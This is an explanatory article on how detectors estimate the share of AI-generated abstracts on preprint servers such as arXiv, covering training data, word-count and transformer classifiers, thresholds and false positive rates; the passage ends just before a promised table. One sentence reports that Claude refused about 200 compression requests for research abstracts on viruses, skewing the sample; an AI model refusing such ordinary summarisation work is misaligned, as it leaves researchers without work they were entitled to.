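# How detectors estimate the share of AI-generated abstracts among scientific preprints, and where the estimates fail

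## What is being counted, and the steps of the count

Since late 2022, researchers have been trying to estimate how much scientific writing passes through large language models (LLMs), programs that write or reword text on request. Most of them work from abstracts, the short summaries that open scientific papers, and many take those abstracts from preprint servers, websites where scientists post papers before peer review. The estimates vary widely. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two research groups studied computer science abstracts posted on the preprint server arXiv in early 2024, and one estimated 35% while the other estimated 18%. For astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimated that 54% of papers from 2025 show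 traces of a language model, but found that only 0.81% of that year's papers disclosed using one.

### Preprints and their abstracts

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before a journal has had other experts review it. Some preprints are never submitted to a journal. The preprint server arXiv, which Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991, now holds more than three million papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and has some scholarly value, but nobody referees it. bioRxiv, which opened in 2013, is a similar server for biology.

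There are far too many preprints for anyone to read them all and judge who or what wrote each one. Contaldi (2026) analysed arXiv's monthly totals and reports a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026. The next month, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

Abstracts suit a count on this scale because they are free to read, available in bulk and uniform. An official dataset offers the abstracts of arXiv's papers, along with dates and subject categories. arXiv requires an abstract with every submission and, according to its help page *Title and Abstract Fields*, rejects any longer than 1,920 characters. Full papers are messier. Saad and Ting had to strip tables, equations, web addresses and affiliation lines out of theirs, and in many papers their software could not recognise some of the section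 headings.

arXiv itself leans on the abstract too. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, learned from a contact there that the server's first automatic filter reads only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on whatever the filter flags.

Gray (2025) notes in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that an abstract usually makes up less than a tenth of a paper's text and is a very constrained form of writing, so its vocabulary may not match the rest of the paper. Preprints reveal changes in writing habits early because authors post them soon after writing them, but arXiv's mix of subjects differs from that of science as a whole.

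### What changed on 30 November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Language models existed earlier, but few scientists wrote with them, and the common writing aids were grammar checkers that changed a few words at a time. After the release, anyone with a web browser could paste in a paragraph and get back a fluent rewrite. Researchers can therefore treat abstracts from before that date as human writing with little risk, but later ones could be human or AI-generated.

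No record shows whether the later abstracts were written with AI. The server receives only the finished text, and any conversation that produced it is held by the author and the company that runs the model. arXiv asks authors to report significant use of such tools, but these reports are a poor guide to actual use. Gray notes that in 2023 fewer than 500 papers in two large indexes of the literature acknowledged using generative AI, although surveys that September suggested that 25–30% of researchers had already used it to help write manuscripts.

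Abrishami, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the proportion of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Mathematicians may have used AI far more by the summer, or they may have become more willing to admit it. The acknowledgements alone are not enough to tell which, so researchers examine the text itself.

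### From dated abstracts to a share

The usual procedure starts with two collections of abstracts, one old enough to be safely treated as human-written and one recent enough that some may be AI-generated. Elazar and Antoniak covered both periods with a dataset of 124,461 arXiv papers, drawing up to 500 a month from each of four fields from 2020 to 2025. The date used for each paper must also be the date of its text, because authors can revise a preprint years later. Saad and Ting used the latest revision of each paper, and they warn that one first posted in 2019 and revised in 2024 can bring post-ChatGPT prose into the supposedly clean years.

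The next step is to collect machine-written text of known origin. Recent abstracts are unsuitable because nobody knows which ones a model wrote, so the common solution is to have a language model reword old human abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in a general science journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them, which gave 91,953 usable rewrites. Each rewrite reports the same science as its original, so the two differ mainly in wording, which is the difference the next step uses. Rewritten abstracts only approximate what authors do, however. A real author might have a model smooth two sentences, or have it draft from notes and then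 edit the draft heavily.

The researchers then train a detector, a program that adjusts its internal settings on labeled examples of human and machine-written text until it can tell the two apart. The detector gives each new abstract a score, which rises as the text looks more machine-written. A score of 0.9 means that the abstract resembles the machine-written training examples much more than the human ones, not that there is a 90% chance the author used ChatGPT.

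To turn scores into a count, the analyst picks a threshold and flags every abstract that scores at or above it. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs to flag 1% of the abstracts from 30,925 held-out papers, which no model had rewritten and no detector had trained on. Users of commercial detectors often face a similar choice. Elazar and Antoniak used Pangram, which sorted texts under verbal labels, and they counted "Possibly AI" as machine-generated along with the two stronger labels. Counting "Possibly AI" as human would have lowered their total or left it unchanged.

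After that the analyst runs the detector over the recent abstracts and counts the flags. The flagged fraction is not yet the answer, because the detector makes mistakes in both directions. An invented corpus of 1,000 abstracts, in which (as never happens in practice) the truth is known, shows how the mistakes enter:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
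| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All abstracts | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The share, or prevalence, is the true fraction of abstracts that are machine-written, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the fraction of human-written abstracts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the fraction of machine-written abstracts that it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%, so the detection rate is 80%. The detector flags 125 abstracts in total (45 human-written and 80 machine-written), so using the flagged fraction as the estimate would give 12.5%.

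The false positive rate is the share of human-written abstracts that a detector flags. People often confuse it with the chance that a given flag is wrong, which can be much higher. In the table, the false positive rate is only 5%, but 45 of the 125 flags (36%) are wrong. This is because human-written abstracts outnumber machine-written ones nine to one, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false positives.

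Finally, the analyst corrects the flagged fraction for both error rates and then has to define what the corrected number measures. The second step is easy to skip, but "machine-written" might mean that a model produced the whole abstract or that it polished a few lines. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues define it as text that ChatGPT substantially altered, beyond corrections to spelling and grammar. A different definition would give a different share of the same abstracts, even if no one made a mistake.

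### A verdict on one author and an estimate for a corpus

Editors and conference organisers use detectors on single submissions. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 a leading computer science conference ran a commercial detector over every submission to one of its tracks and rejected 178 without review, 18.4% of the total. In this use, each error affects particular people. An author who wrote every word may have to contest the verdict, and may have the paper rejected. When the detector misses a text that a model largely wrote, and the author neither disclosed this nor had permission, reviewers and editors who assume that the prose reflects the author's own work are misled.

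If an editor rejected every paper flagged in the table above, 45 people would lose a paper they wrote themselves. The 5% rate keeps the arithmetic simple, and a good detector can have a much lower one. A lower rate would mean fewer wrongly accused authors, but it wouldn't give those who remain a way to prove they wrote their papers.

arXiv asks for a different kind of proof before it punishes an individual. Its threshold for a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported, is "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked machine output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Anyone can look up a reference and find that it is missing. A detector's score offers nothing comparable to check.

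The same errors do less harm when the goal is to estimate the total for a corpus, provided that the analyst knows the error rates. Suppose the analyst sees only the 125 flags, but knows from earlier tests that the detector catches 80% of machine-written abstracts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If *m* is the number of machine-written abstracts, the expected number of flags is 0.80*m* + 0.05(1,000 − *m*), or 50 + 0.75*m*. Setting this equal to 125 gives *m* = 100, the true figure. Epidemiologists have used this method, called the Rogan-Gladen correction, on imperfect medical tests since 1978. The analyst can also calculate that about 45 of the flags are false, but cannot tell which ones.

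The estimate can fail because the rates the analyst "knows from earlier tests" may no longer hold. If authors move to a newer model with a different style, the detector might catch only 50 of the 100 machine-written abstracts. It would then raise 95 flags, 50 of them right and 45 wrong. An analyst who still assumes an 80% detection rate would solve the same equation, get *m* = 60 and report a share of 6% when the true share is 10%. The 95 flags alone would not reveal the mistake, and a larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

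Some researchers estimate the share without classifying individual documents. Liang and colleagues use word frequencies across a whole collection, and Saad and Ting likewise describe their result as "a property of the population rather than a verdict on any one paper". This approach suits abstracts especially well because they are short. The evidence in these studies comes largely from marker words, which are style words such as "delve" and "underscore" that language models use more often than human authors did. Most abstracts have only a few hundred words and contain no markers, and a human may well write "underscore" now and then. A single abstract therefore provides very little evidence, but even a modest excess of marker words is clear across tens of thousands of abstracts.

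### Sentences, abstracts and papers

Headlines tend to report "the percentage of papers written with AI" regardless of what the study counted. Suppose 100 papers each have a ten-sentence abstract. In 40 of them, a model reworded five sentences of the abstract. In another 30, a model was used only on the discussion section. A study of sentences in abstracts would correctly report 20%, since the model reworded 200 of the 1,000. A study of abstracts with any rewording would report 40%, and a study of papers with any trace of model use would report 70%.

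Published estimates count different units. Liang and colleagues' figure of 22.5% for computer science abstracts in September 2024 is a share of sentences. Holzwarth and colleagues instead count documents that show signs of a model's help. For biomedical papers from December 2025, they estimate 68% for abstracts and 89% for the text from introduction to discussion. Length explains part of that gap, because authors have more chances to use a model in a longer text, and marker words are more likely to appear. When Holzwarth and colleagues cut methods sections down to random passages of 255 words, the median length of an abstract, their estimate for those sections fell from 54% to 32%.

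A longer text does not always raise the estimate, because some studies judge the document as a whole instead of looking for any trace of AI writing. Elazar and Antoniak took computer science papers whose abstracts Pangram had flagged and ran the detector on the 430 full texts they could extract. It flagged 57.9% of them. In the remaining papers, the authors may have used a model for the abstract and written most of the body themselves, though a detector error on either text would produce the same result.

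Pangram flagged the abstracts of 23.3% of non-review computer science papers from 2025, and the full text of 16%. The full-text figure could hardly have been higher than the abstract figure, because Elazar and Antoniak ran the full-text test only on papers whose abstracts Pangram had already flagged. The test therefore missed papers with a human-written abstract and an AI-generated body. They think such papers are unlikely to matter much, reasoning that anyone who generates a whole paper also generates the abstract.

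## How a detector is trained on abstracts

A detector learns from two labeled sets of abstracts, one written by humans and one by machines. Researchers have to generate the machine-written set themselves, and how they generate it determines what the detector later classifies as machine writing.

### Building the two classes

Language models are older than ChatGPT, so researchers set an early cutoff date for the human-written examples. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) uses only abstracts from before 30 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, to rule out revisions by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026), a study of detectors on mathematical writing, uses only passages from arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021 and never revised afterwards. These rules keep AI text out of the human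 examples. But a detector for abstracts from 2026 is still trained on human examples from 2021 or before, and scientists' own writing habits may have changed since then.

The machine-written examples are generated from prompts, which differ in how much of the original paper they include. In *Detection of Fake Generated Scientific Abstracts* (2023), GPT-3 wrote abstracts from titles. A model that has only the title must invent the methods and results, so a classifier may succeed by picking up vague or implausible science. Those signs are little help in detecting an abstract that a model wrote from an author's real results.

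Polishing an existing abstract is closer to what many authors do. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) took 2,000 arXiv abstracts from January to October 2022 and had a range of models revise each one under two prompts. In the short prompt, they asked the model to revise the sentences. In the long one, they asked it to act as a professional academic editor.

Other studies use a two-step procedure that Liang and colleagues applied to scientific papers. One prompt has a model compress the abstract into a list of key points, and another has a model expand the list into a paragraph. The list keeps the research content but drops most of the author's phrasing, so the model has to supply its own. Nakajima and Mizuno made their rewrites this way, as did Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026) in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, a study of Japanese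 grant summaries. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura used Claude for the compression step, and it refused about 200 of their 49,683 abstracts, on viruses and other subjects with possible weapons uses, so virology is slightly underrepresented in their machine-written sample.

How much the choice of prompt matters is not settled. *Divergent LLM Adoption* trained 48 classifiers, one for each pairing of eight fields with six revision prompts, and so treated each prompt as producing its own kind of text. But when Geng and colleagues compared a short prompt with a longer one, most of the models they tried produced two versions that were closer to each other than to the original abstract. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, whose short-prompt versions stayed nearer to the originals. So the exact wording of a request for a full revision may not matter much.

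### Clues that have nothing to do with style

A classifier uses whatever separates the human abstracts from the AI rewrites, whether or not it has anything to do with writing. Nakajima and Mizuno found that typography separated the two in their data. The human abstracts had passed through publishing and indexing systems that reduce typography to plain characters, with straight quotation marks, two hyphens for a dash and "CO(2)" for carbon dioxide. The rewrites came directly from the models, with curved quotation marks, proper dashes and markup for italics and subscripts. A classifier could have scored almost perfectly on punctuation alone, and then flagged any author whose word processor uses curved quotation marks.

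Nakajima and Mizuno therefore converted every text to the plain forms, which changed 46.2% of the rewrites and 17.1% of the human abstracts. The conversion may also remove some real evidence of AI writing, if models use more dashes than people do. But the old abstracts had already lost their dashes, so nobody could make that comparison.

Chat models also leave cruder traces, such as the opener "Sure! Here is an essay". *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company Pangram Labs built its commercial detector. Emi and Spero remove such openers, warning that the classifier would otherwise learn to look only for them. Length can also mislead the classifier, because a model given no target length may write consistently longer or shorter abstracts than people do. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura therefore gave the model the character count of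 each original and asked for about the same length.

Researchers set aside some of the labeled abstracts, usually a fifth, to test the trained detector. The human and machine versions of one paper must all go in the same set. If one machine version of a paper on zebrafish heart valves were in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier could label the second correctly because it resembles the first in subject. This would inflate the test result without helping on new papers. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura kept all three versions of each project together for this reason, and Nakajima and Mizuno split their 3,955 papers, rather than their texts, into 3,164 for training and 791 for testing.

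### Counting words

The simplest detectors ignore word order. For every word *w*, the researcher measures its frequency *M*(*w*) in the machine pile and its frequency *H*(*w*) in the human pile. The score of a new abstract is the sum, over all its words, of the logarithm of the ratio:

*S* = Σ log( *M*(*w*) / *H*(*w*) )

A word adds a positive amount to an abstract's score if it is more common in the AI-generated abstracts, a negative amount if it is more common in the human-written ones, and zero (log 1) if it is equally common in both.

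The sum grows quickly, even with three words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), which covers several kinds of text and not only abstracts, reports that "notably" is 27.1 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 20.6 times and "additionally" 6.1 times. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 3.30, 3.03 and 1.81, which add up to 8.13. Undoing the logarithm shows that the three words together are about 3,400 times as probable in AI-edited text as in human text.

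That figure is too high, because the sum treats each word as independent evidence. A person who likes to begin sentences with "additionally" probably likes "consequently" as well, so the method counts one habit twice. It also ignores the ordinary words around the three striking ones. Geng and colleagues found that most models use "the" and "of" less than human authors. If "the" had a ratio of 0.8 (an invented figure), each use would subtract 0.22 from the score, and twelve uses would cancel most of what one "notably" adds.

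Researchers usually use a training procedure to set the weight of each word, which partly corrects the double counting. Logistic regression and several other linear classifiers work this way. The score is still a weighted sum of words or short phrases.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer

Word counts don't capture word order. Most recent detectors instead start from a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies ChatGPT. They use a smaller one, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that is already trained on a large body of general text. Researchers then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own labeled abstracts.

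The program first cuts the abstract into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The layers of the network repeatedly adjust each vector in the light of the others, so the vector for "underscore" differs between a sentence about file names and one about findings. At the end, a single vector *h* stands for the whole abstract. A last layer multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

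*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training uses a loss to measure how wrong each score *p* is. The loss is −log *p* for a machine-written abstract and −log(1 − *p*) for a human one, so a machine-written abstract has a loss of 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. After each small batch of abstracts, the program slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to lower the loss. Nakajima and Mizuno fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million such settings, on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, going through the full set four times in batches of eight.

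Detectors can be close to perfect on held-out text. Koshiba and Ida-Kimura trained a Japanese version of BERT and report 99.7% accuracy. The model mislabeled 278 of 49,683 human abstracts (0.6%) and 149 of 98,962 machine-generated ones (0.2%).

A transformer does much better than a word-based classifier on harder material. Huang and colleagues removed passages of prose from arXiv papers and had 15 language models write replacements in each paper's style, based on the rest of the paper. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of human passages. On text extracted from PDFs, a classifier based on words and word pairs caught 25% of the passages by the five most advanced models, while a fine-tuned transformer with 27 billion parameters caught 92%.

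### Statistics that need no training

Some detectors use no labeled examples at all. They rely on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can run a finished abstract through a model and record how probable each token was, given the words before it. The average of the negative logarithms is the log-perplexity:

log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

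Here *L* is the number of tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. Models tend to choose more probable tokens than people do, so a low value is a sign of machine writing.

Perplexity can mislead in both directions. An abstract full of rare gene names has high perplexity whoever wrote it, and *DACTYL* (2025) notes that a prompt can raise the perplexity of machine text at will by combining words that seldom appear together. Famous human texts that the model saw in training have low perplexity, and Emi and Spero give the Declaration of Independence as an example. This second problem matters for preprints because the detector's human-written examples come from old arXiv papers, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge are probably in the training data of today's models.

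*DetectGPT* (2023) compares an abstract with slightly altered copies instead of looking at its probability alone. Another model, T5, makes the copies, for example by replacing a few short phrases. The scoring model then computes the log probability of the original and of each copy. The probability curvature is the original's log probability minus the copies' average. Suppose a machine-written abstract has a log probability of −300 and its copies average −320. The difference is 20, because the model generated wording to which it assigns a high probability, and almost any change lowers it. A human-written abstract might have a log probability of −400 and its copies an average of −401, because a random change is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it.

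Scoring every altered copy with the model is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids this by calculating from the model's probabilities for each token instead.

Binoculars, a method from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), deals with the rare gene names. It divides the log-perplexity under one model by the log of a cross-perplexity, which compares the predictions of two models at every position and is high wherever the next word is hard to predict. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) writes the ratio as

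*B* = log PPL(*M*₁) / log X-PPL(*M*₁, *M*₂)

and counts a text as machine-written if *B* falls below a threshold. Suppose an abstract on an obscure protein has a log-perplexity of 3.5, which looks human, but the log cross-perplexity is 5.0. The ratio is 0.70. The wording is much more predictable than the subject would lead one to expect, which suggests a machine. A person's abstract on the same protein might have a log-perplexity of 5.1 and a ratio of 1.02.

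These methods still need human text to set the threshold, and they do badly on recent scientific writing. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each detected under 1% of the advanced models' prose.

### How Pangram trained its detector

Commercial detectors are usually closed, but Emi and Spero describe how they trained an early version of Pangram. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 3 million scientific papers, and set 4 million aside for testing. They then used "mirror prompts" to have a model write texts on the same topic and of the same length as given human documents. Some prompts also include the human document's opening sentences, so that the model continues in the author's style and its text is harder to classify.

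Accuracy leveled off at around 40,000 random examples per type of text, and even a million examples in total did not raise it above 98%. According to Emi and Spero, this is because most texts are easy, and once the network classifies them correctly, the loss is almost zero and leaves little to adjust.

They therefore searched for difficult examples, a technique known as hard negative mining. They ran the half-trained classifier over the large human pool and collected the documents it wrongly flagged. They then had language models write a mirror of each, added both to the training set and trained again, repeating the process until the classifier stopped improving. On held-out scientific papers, the false positive rate fell from 1.54% to 0.04%.

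The gain is large, but the held-out papers came from the same collections as the training papers. Emi and Spero also searched only for human texts that the classifier flagged as AI-generated, not for machine texts that it missed.

In later versions, Pangram trains its detector on the degree of AI editing, using a method called EditLens that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). In *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), scores up to 0.25 count as human, those between 0.25 and 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, those from 0.5 up to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and those of 0.75 or more as AI. The company withdraws old versions. It retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, so nobody outside the company can now repeat a count that used it.

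### A test on GPT-4.1 abstracts

In *Detection of AI-generated Content in Scientific Abstracts*, Estevanell-Valladares, Picazo-Izquierdo and Mitkov (2025) compared several of these approaches on the same abstracts. They collected English abstracts published before 2021 in 12 fields, from medicine and physics to sociology. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the first ten pages of each paper and asked it to write an abstract. Since the model had the paper, it did not need to invent results. They put 80% of the papers in the training set and 20% in the test set, keeping each paper's original and generated abstracts in the same set.

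They also asked several large language models whether a human or a machine wrote each abstract, without showing them any examples. The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of assigned labels that were right) with recall (the share of texts in a class that the method found), and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small transformer, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.974 |
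| Linear classifier on the words present | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.490 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.487 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.494 | 0.332 |

The prompted models could barely distinguish human abstracts from machine-written ones. A program that always answered "human" would have an accuracy of 0.50 on these balanced sets and an average F1 of 0.333, and Qwen3-235B's results were almost identical. GPT-4.1 could not identify the machine-written abstracts, although it had written all of them.

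The near tie among the top detectors is less informative than it looks because the test set is small. The human abstracts contain 157,267 words in total. At 150 to 200 words each, that is roughly 800 to 1,000 papers, with perhaps 160 to 210 pairs in the test set. A difference of 0.002 in accuracy is then about one abstract.

Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues counted more words in the human abstracts than in the machine ones in 11 of the 12 fields, and in education the machine abstracts were 31% shorter. This contradicts their suggestion that the classifiers may have benefited from the machine abstracts being longer, though the classifiers may have benefited from their being shorter. They conclude that shallow features of wording are enough to separate human from machine abstracts, which fits their data.

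Huang and colleagues found a gap of 67 percentage points between similar methods, and the test conditions probably explain much of it. They used 15 language models instead of one, asked for text in the paper's own style, and allowed only one false flag per thousand human passages. Two detectors with 97% accuracy can perform very differently under that limit.

### Why a high test score may not carry over

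A real collection of preprints differs from the test set in most respects that matter. One is that the test set has equal numbers of human-written and machine-written abstracts. A detector that misclassifies 2.6% of each class would wrongly flag 26 of every 1,000 abstracts from 2019, when none were machine-written. The balance also affects what a single score means. If nine in ten test abstracts with a score of 0.9 are machine-written, only half of the abstracts with that score would be machine-written in a corpus where one abstract in ten is.

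In the study by Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote every machine abstract used for training and testing, but authors use many models whose writing differs. Geng and colleagues found that most of their models strongly prefer "furthermore" but GPT-5 nano does not. Even a commercial detector can miss text from newer models. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), Pangram 3.2 labeled 66% of GPT-5.4's versions of arXiv abstracts as fully human, though a later update largely fixed the problem.

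The study also generated all its AI abstracts the same way, by having the model draft the whole abstract from ten pages and leaving the draft unedited. An abstract that an author and a model wrote together fits neither the human nor the AI category.

Human text can also differ from the test set. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages in a control collection, although at the same threshold it had flagged only 1% of the human text in a benchmark. The researchers counted every flag in the control collection as an error, so some may have been correct. Still, a detector trained only on polished journal abstracts may well misclassify some of the more varied ones that people post to a preprint server.

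### How much a short text can show

Abstracts are short. Pangram refuses texts of fewer than 50 words. To explain the limit, the company compares a human text containing "a chance to delve into the" with an AI text containing "opportunity to delve into this", and says that nobody could tell them apart from those few words.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how evidence builds up with length. Suppose that each word adds 0.02 on average to the word-count score of a machine text and subtracts 0.02 from that of a human text, and that individual words scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average score grows in proportion to the number of words, but the scatter of the total grows only with its square root. If the detector flags everything above zero, the errors shrink quickly:

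| Words | Average score, machine / human | Scatter of the total | Texts on the wrong side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +1 / −1 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 200 | +4 / −4 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 800 | +16 / −16 | 5.7 | 0.2% |

A fine-tuned transformer gets more information from each word than this, and it can do very well on abstracts fully rewritten by a model whose output it has trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors typically caught 99.9% of rewrites when they had trained on output from the same model version. Longer documents are still easier to classify because a detector can split a paper into sections and average their scores, whereas an abstract usually fits into one.

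The shortage of words matters most for lightly edited abstracts. If a model wrote 50 words of a 200-word abstract and the author wrote the rest, then with the same invented numbers, the model's words would add 1 to the score on average and the author's words would subtract 3, for a total of −2. The detector would flag 24% of such abstracts, compared with 8% of abstracts written entirely by their authors.

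## Choosing the threshold, and the human abstracts it wrongly flags

In the invented example of 200-word abstracts, a detector that flagged every score above zero wrongly flagged 8% of the human ones. An analyst can lower that rate by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more machine-written abstracts, so the analyst needs to know how many false flags each threshold produces.

### Setting the threshold on human abstracts

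The usual method needs only human text. The analyst scores old abstracts that the detector did not train on and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, the score that only 1% of them reach. For most of their experiments, Nakajima and Mizuno used a random 5,000 of their 30,925 held-out abstracts, so the 50 highest-scoring abstracts determined each threshold. They set a separate threshold for each detector because a score of 0.9 from one may not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

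The abstracts used to set the threshold have to be new to the detector because training lowers the scores of the human examples it uses. A threshold based on those scores would be too low, and the detector would flag more than 1% of new human abstracts. As a check, Nakajima and Mizuno ran one of their detectors on 791 more human abstracts, repeating the experiment ten times with different random splits. It flagged 0.8% on average, close to the intended 1%.

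A lower target false positive rate requires more human text. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated ideas rather than wording, uses 80,000 human documents and sets a threshold only if at least 25 of them are expected to score above it. That allows targets down to about 0.03%. Huang and colleagues calibrated on about 350,000 passages from old arXiv papers and used targets as low as 0.001%, where the threshold depends on only three or four passages. Under the 25-document rule, the lowest target they could use would be about 0.007%.

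### What a stricter threshold costs

The averages of −4 and +4 and the scatter of 2.8 from the invented example are enough to work out the effect of each threshold:

| Threshold | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Machine-written abstracts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 92% |
| 2.6 | 1% | 69% |
| 4.7 | 0.1% | 40% |

Plotting the third column against the second for every possible threshold gives the trade-off curve, known as the ROC curve. A better detector has a higher curve, but reducing its false flags still means missing more AI text. Huang and colleagues built a detector that reads images of pages. It caught 92% of mathematical proofs by advanced models at a threshold that allowed one false flag per thousand human passages, and about 67% at a threshold that allowed one per hundred thousand.

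Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so a perfect detector has an area of 1. The area can be misleading, because two detectors with similar areas can catch different shares of machine-written text at the same threshold. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They ran Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on both versions. The areas were 0.98 for Pangram and 0.92 for GPTZero. At a threshold of 0.5, neither detector flagged any of the originals, but Pangram caught 64% of the rewrites and GPTZero only 38%.

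Most of the area under the ROC curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags a third of all human authors. Many recent studies therefore fix a low false positive rate and report how much machine text the detector catches at that rate. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026), a study of detectors for web platforms, uses 0.1% because a wrongly flagged writer may lose a review or an account. An analyst who only wants a count has less reason to be so strict, but a low rate still means that the count includes few human abstracts.

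Commercial detectors come with preset thresholds, which are usually strict. Huang and colleagues found that Pangram 4's own labels caught 69% of advanced models' prose in text extracted from PDFs. Moving the threshold to a false positive rate of 0.1% raised this to 87%. But they could afford to score only 3,000 human passages, so just three false positives determined the new threshold.

### How far to trust a measured rate

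A detector that flags none of the human abstracts in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* abstracts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So a test with no false positives among *n* human abstracts rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

Karr and colleagues tested 306 old abstracts, so 3/*n* is 0.98%, and their result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 old journal abstracts through Pangram, which labeled one AI-generated and the rest human, a rate of 0.02% with a 95% interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%.

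The largest of these tests is in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which was co-written by an employee of Pangram's maker. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents, which puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at about 0.03%. But the researchers had first removed all non-English texts and other documents whose human authorship they doubted, and most of the remaining documents were not abstracts. The 3/*n* rule accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for differences between the test documents and the abstracts the analyst wants to count.

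### The same rate in different corpora

A false positive rate matters more when there are more human abstracts to flag. In a collection of 900 human abstracts and 100 machine-written ones, a rate of 1% produces 9 false flags, and a rate of 12% produces 108, more than the number of machine-written abstracts. A rate of 12% is realistic for careless screening. Nakajima and Mizuno reached 11.9% when they ran 23 detectors, each set to a 1% false positive rate, and flagged every abstract that any of them flagged.

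The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of machine-written abstracts and varies their number:

| Machine-written, of 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged fraction | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 10 | 1.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 12% | 9 | 119 | 12.8% | 93% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9.9% | 9% |
| 100 | 12% | 90 | 108 | 19.8% | 55% |
| 400 | 1% | 360 | 6 | 36.6% | 2% |
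| 400 | 12% | 360 | 72 | 43.2% | 17% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, half of the flags are wrong when 1% of the abstracts are machine-written, and almost none are wrong when the share is 40%. False flags therefore distort estimates most for the months just after ChatGPT's release, when few authors can have used it. In a recent computer science corpus, an error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate hardly changes the estimate.

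### "Mixed" labels

With a commercial detector, the choice of which labels to count can matter much more than the exact threshold. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of 2023–2025 abstracts it flagged fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%. But Pangram and GPTZero also label some text as partly human and partly AI, and an analyst has to decide whether to count it.

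A study of university admissions shows the effect of that decision on human writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words, so the essays are a little longer than most abstracts. The deadline in 2022 fell one day after the release of ChatGPT, and the study counts every flag from 2020 to 2022 as an error. The table gives the percentage of essays that each detector flagged:

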